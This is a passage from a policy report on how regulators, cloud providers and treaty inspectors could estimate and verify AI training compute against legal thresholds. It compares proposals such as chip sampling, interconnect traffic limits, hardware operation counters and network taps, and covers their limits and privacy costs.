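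Two examples in the guidelines show how much the assumed utilization can matter. For an image model trained for 200,000 hours on A100 GPUs, the Commission assumes 50% utilization and a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second, which gives about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If the true utilization was below 46%, the model used less than 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. The estimate for a language model trained for 370,000 hours on H100s is 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would stay above the threshold at any utilization over 8%.

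Under the guidelines, every operation counts the same whatever its number format, so operations in 4-bit arithmetic count in full. An observer who doesn't know which format was used in training therefore has to allow for the fastest one the chip supports.

The guidelines recommend 6ND for "large" dense transformers, which a footnote defines as models whose parameter count is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. A model with a billion parameters would pass this test even with a context of a billion tokens. The footnote should probably refer to the model's width instead, since attention adds little compute only when the width is well above one twelfth of the context length. For Llama 3.1 405B with a context of 131,072 tokens, attention adds about two thirds to the 6ND estimate, yet the model easily counts as large under the Commission's wording.

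### Which computation counts

Developers count only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters toward the 10²³ FLOP threshold, but they have to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities toward the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, with some exceptions. The table compares the Commission's rules for the higher threshold with what a cloud provider could see.

| Activity | Counts toward 10²⁵? | What the provider sees |
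|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes | Training with gradient synchronization |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Text generation without gradients |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Text generation without gradients |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No | Text generation without gradients |
| Training a reward model | No | A separate training job |
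| Training a parent model for distillation | No | A separate training job |
| Experiments that only teach researchers something | No | Separate training jobs |
| Repeating the forward pass to save memory | No | Busy chips during a training step |

Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, called the parent. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning.

Synthetic data is the hardest of these for an outsider to account for. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 1 trillion. Generating them takes 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP needed to train a model of the same size on the tokens kept. The computation for generating the data no longer counts if the developer publishes the dataset, and no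 measurement of the chips or the network could reveal whether the developer has done so.

A provider who estimates compute from a customer's chip-hours will include a lot of work that doesn't count toward the threshold, such as experiments and repeated forward passes.

California's definition has no comparable list and doesn't mention synthetic data, so the same model could have a lower compute total under it than under the EU guidelines.

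### From accuracy to a decision

Suppose an observer knows that the true figure is within a factor of two of the estimate. If the estimate is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure is at most 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU limit. If the estimate is 3 × 10²⁵, the true figure is at least 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the limit. If the estimate is 8 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵, so the model could be on either side of the limit. In general, if the estimate may be wrong by a factor of k in either direction, it shows that a model is below a limit L only if the estimate is less than L/k, and above L only if the estimate is more than k × L.

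| Accuracy of the estimate | Shows the model is below 10²⁵ if | Shows the model is above 10²⁵ if |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30% of the estimate | Below 7.7 × 10²⁴ | Above 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Within a factor of two | Below 5 × 10²⁴ | Above 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Within a factor of three | Below 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Above 3 × 10²⁵ |

For California's limit of 10²⁶, all of these figures are ten times as high.

An observer can apply the same rule to chip-hours. If utilization on H100s is between 10% and 50% of the 16-bit peak, a run of less than 5.6 million H100-hours stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, and one of more than 28 million exceeded it. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 2.7 million hours on chips with the same peak speed, which is clearly below the threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million, which is clearly above it. *Beam*'s pretraining used the equivalent of 7.3 million H100-hours, so an outsider couldn't have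 told whether it crossed the threshold, though its developer could have by counting operations.

An uncertainty range usually leaves some chance that the true figure lies outside it. Epoch AI's "Confident" label, for example, means a 90% chance that the estimate is within a factor of three of the true figure. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with that label leaves about a 15% chance that the true figure is below 10²⁵, and an estimate of 5 × 10²⁴ leaves the same chance that it is above. A 15% chance that a model exceeds the threshold may be enough for a regulator to ask its developer for records, but even an 85% chance is weak grounds for a fine.

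The largest models are the easiest to classify. If Sacks's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP is right, an estimate three times too low would still put a leading model well above every limit in the table of laws. Smaller models near a limit are harder to classify, and there are probably many of them, since Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Adding up runs, sites and providers

Both the EU and California count compute cumulatively, so the legal total can include work at several sites or cloud providers. This weakens any conclusion that a model is below the limit. Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages with three providers, and each stage takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each provider estimates its own stage correctly, and even doubling that estimate would leave it below the EU limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Together, the three stages take 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the limit.

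The chip-hour ceiling has the same weakness, because it covers only one provider's chips. If a provider's estimate is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, accurate to a factor of two, the true figure could be as high as 8 × 10²⁴. Another 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a different site would then reach the limit, and 2,048 H100s at 40% utilization could perform that in 29 days.

A conclusion that a model is above the limit is more reliable than a conclusion that it is below. If one provider can show that a single training run used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, computation elsewhere can only add to the total. But the provider has to be sure that the computation counts toward the limit and that it all went into one model.

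Adding estimates from several providers cancels some of the error if each provider misjudges utilization independently, but not if they all make the same mistake. If they all assume 40% utilization for a job that ran at 20%, the total will be twice the true figure.

Earlier training is also easy to miss. A provider that hosts only the last stage sees gradients of the same size whether the parameters started out random or came from a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP elsewhere. A final stage of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would look like a small job, although it brings the model's total to 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

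A model can even pass the limit with almost no new computation, because developers sometimes average the parameters of several models, and the European Commission counts the training behind all of them. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then trains two copies further with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Each copy has used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the base. Averaging the copies produces a model with a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, counting the base once.

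The EU uses a different test for companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a company generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't know or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

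To check this from outside, an observer would have to estimate the compute used by both the modification and the original run. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of four. A modification that appeared to use 20% of the original compute might have used from 5% to 80%.

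## Proposals to verify training compute from traffic and chip-hours

The EU, California and New York rely on developers to report their own training compute. Researchers have proposed ways for a cloud provider or a foreign inspector to check those reports. Some would estimate compute from records, as in the previous sections, while others would sample chips, cap traffic or count operations inside the hardware.

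### Compute accounting by cloud providers

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers verify training compute, using a method they call compute accounting. The provider first applies the chip-time formula to billing data, with an assumed utilization. If it has more detailed data, it can replace the assumed utilization with measurements from performance counters, memory traffic, power draw or the data passing between machines.

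They judged this feasible for large-scale pretraining because providers already collect most of the data. In interviews, six providers said they often use such measurements to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. This is evidence that the data exists, but showing that the estimates are accurate would require testing them on runs of known size.

Even the measured figure is an upper bound, because some of the operations may have been unrelated to the job. To assign compute to a particular job, the provider has to classify what the chips were doing. Automatic classifiers have told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy, but mostly on jobs the researchers ran themselves. Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggest asking customers to declare what they intend to run, comparing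 the declaration with the measurements, and following up when the two don't match.

The provider also has to decide which customers to examine. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. The chip-time formula gives only about 38,000 chips when used with the H100's 16-bit peak. A provider that examined only clusters of 60,000 chips or more would miss some that are large enough for such a run.

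They recommend recording the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer who trains a model in stages with several providers can keep each total below a threshold, but each provider would still see a cluster fast enough to exceed it. They also argue that splitting a run is impractical if the threshold is just above the compute used to train current models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much compute, so the developer would have to find more than ten large providers. This argument doesn't apply to a model only slightly above the threshold, because a developer could split its training between two providers.

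The scheme depends on the provider's honesty. Google trains models in its own data centers, while OpenAI has had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude in false reporting. They suggest spot checks, a register of chip sales and protection for whistleblowers.

### Sampling chips under a treaty

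A treaty inspector has even less reason to trust a provider, because the state being inspected may control it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that software built into each accelerator save evidence of what the chip was doing, and that inspectors check a random sample of chips rather than estimate compute from outside.

The system has four steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the accelerator pauses and copies the model parameters in its memory to the operator's storage. The chip keeps a hash, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it.
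2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. The operator has to produce a transcript that explains each one.
4. The two sides rerun parts of the transcript to check that it really leads to the saved parameters. An inspector with a genuine transcript can work out the training compute directly.

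The number of chips to inspect depends on the chance q that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence of the run. To find at least one such chip with probability p, inspectors need to check:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Suppose an operator owns 100,000 H100s and secretly spreads a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP over a year. By Shavit's figures, this takes at least 314 chips at full speed, or 0.31% of the total. A chip that saves its parameters every ten days on average has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 30 days, so q is about 0.30%. To have a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end, inspectors would have to check about 770 chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP), they would have to check about 24,000, nearly a quarter of the operator's chips.

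Shavit also estimates how many inspectors it would take to monitor the whole world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that is 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections rises in proportion to both the number of chips and their speed.

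This method requires no guesses about number formats, parallel layouts or utilization. But the calculation applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold, because parameters saved before a run crosses the threshold look like those of a permitted run. Shavit also found no reliable way to distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The inspector also has to trust the software on the chip, which the chipmaker could have written to help the operator cheat.

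### Matching declared work to chip-hours

Baker and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for a stricter test, in which the operator declares every large job and the inspector checks whether those jobs account for nearly all the computation the chips could have performed.

The simplest version uses chip-hours:

Chip-hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × MFU)

Suppose an operator ran 2,048 H100s for 90 days, or 4.42 million chip-hours, and declared a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% MFU, this training would use all of the chip-hours. But the inspector can't rule out a higher MFU and might assume 50%. The declared run would then account for only 3.54 million chip-hours, and the other 0.88 million would be enough for a second run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An honest operator that achieved 40% would therefore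 appear to be hiding something. If the inspector instead assumed 40% and the operator secretly achieved 50%, the operator could hide a run of that size.

The hidden run in this example would be well below 10²⁵ FLOP, but larger sites could hide more compute. With 100,000 H100s, the unexplained 20% would be 43 million chip-hours, enough for 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable MFU from similar jobs or from detailed models of the hardware. The inspector could also help an inefficient operator reach that MFU, and might charge for the help because it would lower the operator's power bills.

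Another version estimates the total number of operations from power draw. The inspector then has to allow for repeated work, because if the software repeats the whole forward pass, a quarter of the operations look unexplained. The agreement could ban this, but that would make training considerably less efficient. Power is also hard to convert into operations, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, clock speed and cooling.

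The inspector could instead compare each job's power or traffic pattern with that of a verified job. This avoids estimating efficiency, but an operator might finish the declared job in fewer hours with the same pattern and use the time saved for something else.

In every version, the inspector also has to confirm that the declared jobs ran, by rerunning random parts of them on computers both sides trust. An operator could still inflate its declarations, for example by claiming to have run a job more often than it did or by submitting code that includes calculations the chips never performed.

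### Limiting traffic instead of interpreting it

Scher and Thiergart propose that an inspector can leave chip-hours unexplained if they come from a group of chips whose connection to the outside is too slow for the group to join a large training run.

One proposal gives the example of a data center divided into pods of 128 H100s, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow link to everything else. A pod could still answer users' questions, because prompts and answers are short pieces of text. Pods couldn't efficiently train a large model together, because they would have to exchange gradients over the slow links.

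The estimates use Llama 3.1 405B as the example. In ordinary training, each pod would send and receive about 810 GB of two-byte gradients per 6.2-second step, or 131 GB per second in each direction. For inference, Meta reported that 16 GPUs processed about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, which scales to 40,000 for a pod. Each token takes 17 bits, enough to identify one of 128,000 possible tokens, so the pod needs 85 KB per second. Generating answers is slower and needs only about 17 KB per second.

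Training produces 1.5 million times as much traffic as inference, but an operator could narrow the gap with low-communication methods such as DiLoCo. Scher and Thiergart allow for synchronizing 100 times less often and compressing the gradients 100-fold, which brings training traffic down to 13.1 MB per second. Published experiments support each factor separately, but mostly on models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and the compression result comes from fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that multiplying the two factors is a rough guess.

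| Use of a 128-chip pod | Traffic in each direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB per second |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 MB per second |
| Suggested limit | 125 KB per second (1 Mb per second) |
| Inference, reading prompts | 85 KB per second |

The suggested limit would slow even low-communication training about 100-fold. Scher and Thiergart also consider an operator who arranges 128 pods as one long pipeline, so that only activations travel between them. If each token's activations are 5,000 two-byte values, or 10 KB, the link could carry 12.5 tokens per second, whereas Llama's training processed about 2.7 million per second. Even if the operator compressed the activations 100-fold, the pipeline would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's training.

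Setting a traffic limit requires much less precision than estimating model size. Wrong assumptions about number formats or software can double or halve an estimated parameter count, but they hardly affect a traffic limit, which only has to fall between the traffic needed for inference and the traffic needed for training. Even a tenfold error in the estimate of ordinary training traffic would leave a gap of more than a factor of 100,000. The limit also physically restricts the pod, so it works even if nobody interprets the traffic correctly.

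But it also establishes less, because an inspector learns only that the pod didn't take part in a larger run, not how much compute it used. A pod of 128 H100s at 40% utilization would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the missing compute figure hardly matters for that threshold. But a pod of 128 GB300s could reach it in about half a year at full 8-bit speed, so the permitted pod size would have to shrink as chips get faster.

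The limit also interferes with legitimate work. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 1 Mb per second would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest briefly allowing a fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. An operator could use that connection to synchronize a hidden training run. But at 6.2 seconds per step, the pods would have to train separately for almost 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the DiLoCo experiment that Scher and Thiergart cite.

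Enforcing the limit requires cameras, inspections and network equipment with a visible slow or fast setting, but no access to code. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden connections, if necessary by enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Scher and Thiergart expect that this could be ready in less than two years. They warn that the limit would not stop pods from generating synthetic data, which could come to account for a large part of the compute behind a model.

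### A prototype on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on a cluster of two machines with two A100s each. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion. Traffic between the machines averaged 2 to 3 GB per second in both cases, compared with about 10 KB per second for a language model answering questions.

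They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but each synchronization still caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB per second. Their alarm threshold was 1 MB per second, so the monitor detected the run.

Image generation came closest to triggering a false alarm, with traffic peaking at about 700 KB (5.6 Mb) per second. That is below their threshold but more than five times the 1 Mb per second that Scher and Thiergart suggested. Short videos produced less traffic because they took longer to compute.

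The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly worked with five-minute averages, so an operator could send data between readings. To counter this, Sarbakysh and Moskvin added an alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour. An operator might still avoid both alarms by sending data slowly. One synchronization of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at two bytes per value, so it would have to be spread evenly over a little more than eight hours. The DiLoCo run was easy to detect partly because it sent its data in bursts. A physical cap on the link would not depend on the sampling interval, but it would not stop an operator who could train with so little communication.

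Sarbakysh and Moskvin say their version is trivially easy to fake, because the monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines. The software also monitored only the main network connection and the links inside each machine. The language model used for inference fitted on one machine, so the connection between the two machines carried little besides prompts and answers. Commercial services often spread a model over dozens of GPUs, so a traffic limit would have to surround the whole group. The researchers didn't test reinforcement learning or low-rank adapters, both of which can produce much less gradient traffic than pretraining.

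Faster inference could be a bigger problem for the approach. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a pod of 72 recent GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, could need 1.4 MB per second, which exceeds both their threshold and Scher and Thiergart's. Training the same model with ten-second steps would need about 134 GB per second in each direction. If low-communication methods cut training traffic 10,000-fold, it would be only about nine times the inference traffic. No bandwidth limit could then allow full-speed inference and still slow training 100-fold, unless the operator compressed the text or used smaller pods.

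### Counting operations in hardware

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which adds a small processor to each accelerator to count operations directly. The processor and accelerator would sit in an enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the accelerator in response.

They argue that ordinary accounting is too easy to falsify. A developer with its own data center could claim to use 80% of its chips for inference when all of them are training one model. It could also present successive parts of one training run as unrelated jobs.

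In this design, all data entering or leaving an accelerator passes through the added processor. The accelerator starts with an empty memory and a count of zero. Whenever it sends data to another accelerator, the processor attaches a log of how many operations each accelerator has contributed so far. The receiving processor adds any new accelerators to its own log and keeps the higher count for those already listed.

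Keeping a separate count for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would return a total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, and A would add its 2,000 again to get 5,000. With separate counts, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A log for a million accelerators would take only about 30 MB.

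Because the log stays attached to the data, synchronizing infrequently or moving to another site doesn't hide any computation. But a developer could disguise a partly trained model as ordinary training data from outside the system and start a new count. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect such data or that the system accept it only after a delay. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a delay of three months, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷.

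The result could still differ from the total that a law requires. The European Commission excludes repeated forward passes, but this count would include them. The Commission also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, which this count might miss if the accelerator never sent the data. Each local count also needs a reliable source, such as the chip's performance counters.

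Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in counting would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development. Modifying the network cards of existing accelerators could be faster. Petrie and Aarne outline a research program for this that would cost $10 million to $100 million.

### Recording the content of traffic

Network taps copy the data on a link instead of only measuring its volume. Baker and colleagues consider taps between individual chips very difficult, because these links carry terabytes per second and often use proprietary technology. Links between machines carry around 100 GB per second and would be easier to tap, but a single tap would still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds. The inspector would therefore have to store only random samples, and would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from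 such samples that a cluster ran only the declared code.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) instead proposes putting the taps where data enters and leaves the data center. A device there sends the inspector hashes of all the traffic, and the operator stores the original data. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers rerun the declared work and check that it produces the recorded output. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

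An operator might try to hide messages in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers. The device would therefore resend packets at controlled times and replace free header fields with random numbers that both sides help generate. Optical splitters give each side its own copy of the signals, so neither has to trust a processor built by the other.

Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but not a working device. The device would make it hard for an operator to smuggle out the results of undeclared work, but it wouldn't directly detect the work. Gradient traffic stays inside the data center, so these taps provide no information about the size of a model in training. Cankaya and colleagues are working on taps for the internal network as an additional safeguard.

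### What verification reveals about the customer

The measurements used to check a developer's compute can also reveal its trade secrets. In the Llama example, complete traffic records would show the approximate number of parameters, the model's width, its number of layers, the batch size and how efficiently the cluster ran. Meta published these figures, but many developers keep theirs private. The proposals differ in how much of this information an inspector would learn.

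| Proposal | What the inspector or regulator receives | What the inspector has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and colleagues | Compute estimates from billing and network records | The cloud provider |
| Shavit | Hashes from sampled chips and proof of the matching training runs | The chip's software and a complete register of chips |
| Baker and colleagues | Results of checks on declared jobs, with power or traffic measurements | The sensors and the computers used for reruns |
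| Scher and Thiergart | The setting and speed of each pod's connection | The network equipment and the absence of hidden links |
| Petrie and Aarne | A signed count of operations | The added processor and its enclosure |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Hashes of traffic and the results of reruns | Physical monitoring of the site and the rerun facility |

The traffic limit reveals the least, because the inspector needs only the speed of the connection and the data can stay encrypted. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that even byte totals could reveal something about the models in use, though they consider this risk easy to reduce. Taps and reruns need the actual data. The proposal by Cankaya and colleagues keeps that data from the inspector, but the operator would have to store users' prompts and answers for as long as the agreement required, which creates its own privacy risk.

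Some cloud providers develop models that compete with their customers' models, so a provider that calculated a customer's parameter count for a regulator could also use it in its own business. Governments may also demand the records. Heim and colleagues cite a Chinese law that requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and US surveillance orders that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022.

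A provider can avoid much of this exposure by starting with billing records. It would then need to analyze traffic only for customers whose chip-hours could have supplied more compute than the legal threshold. It could give the regulator a range for total compute without disclosing the model's size or design.
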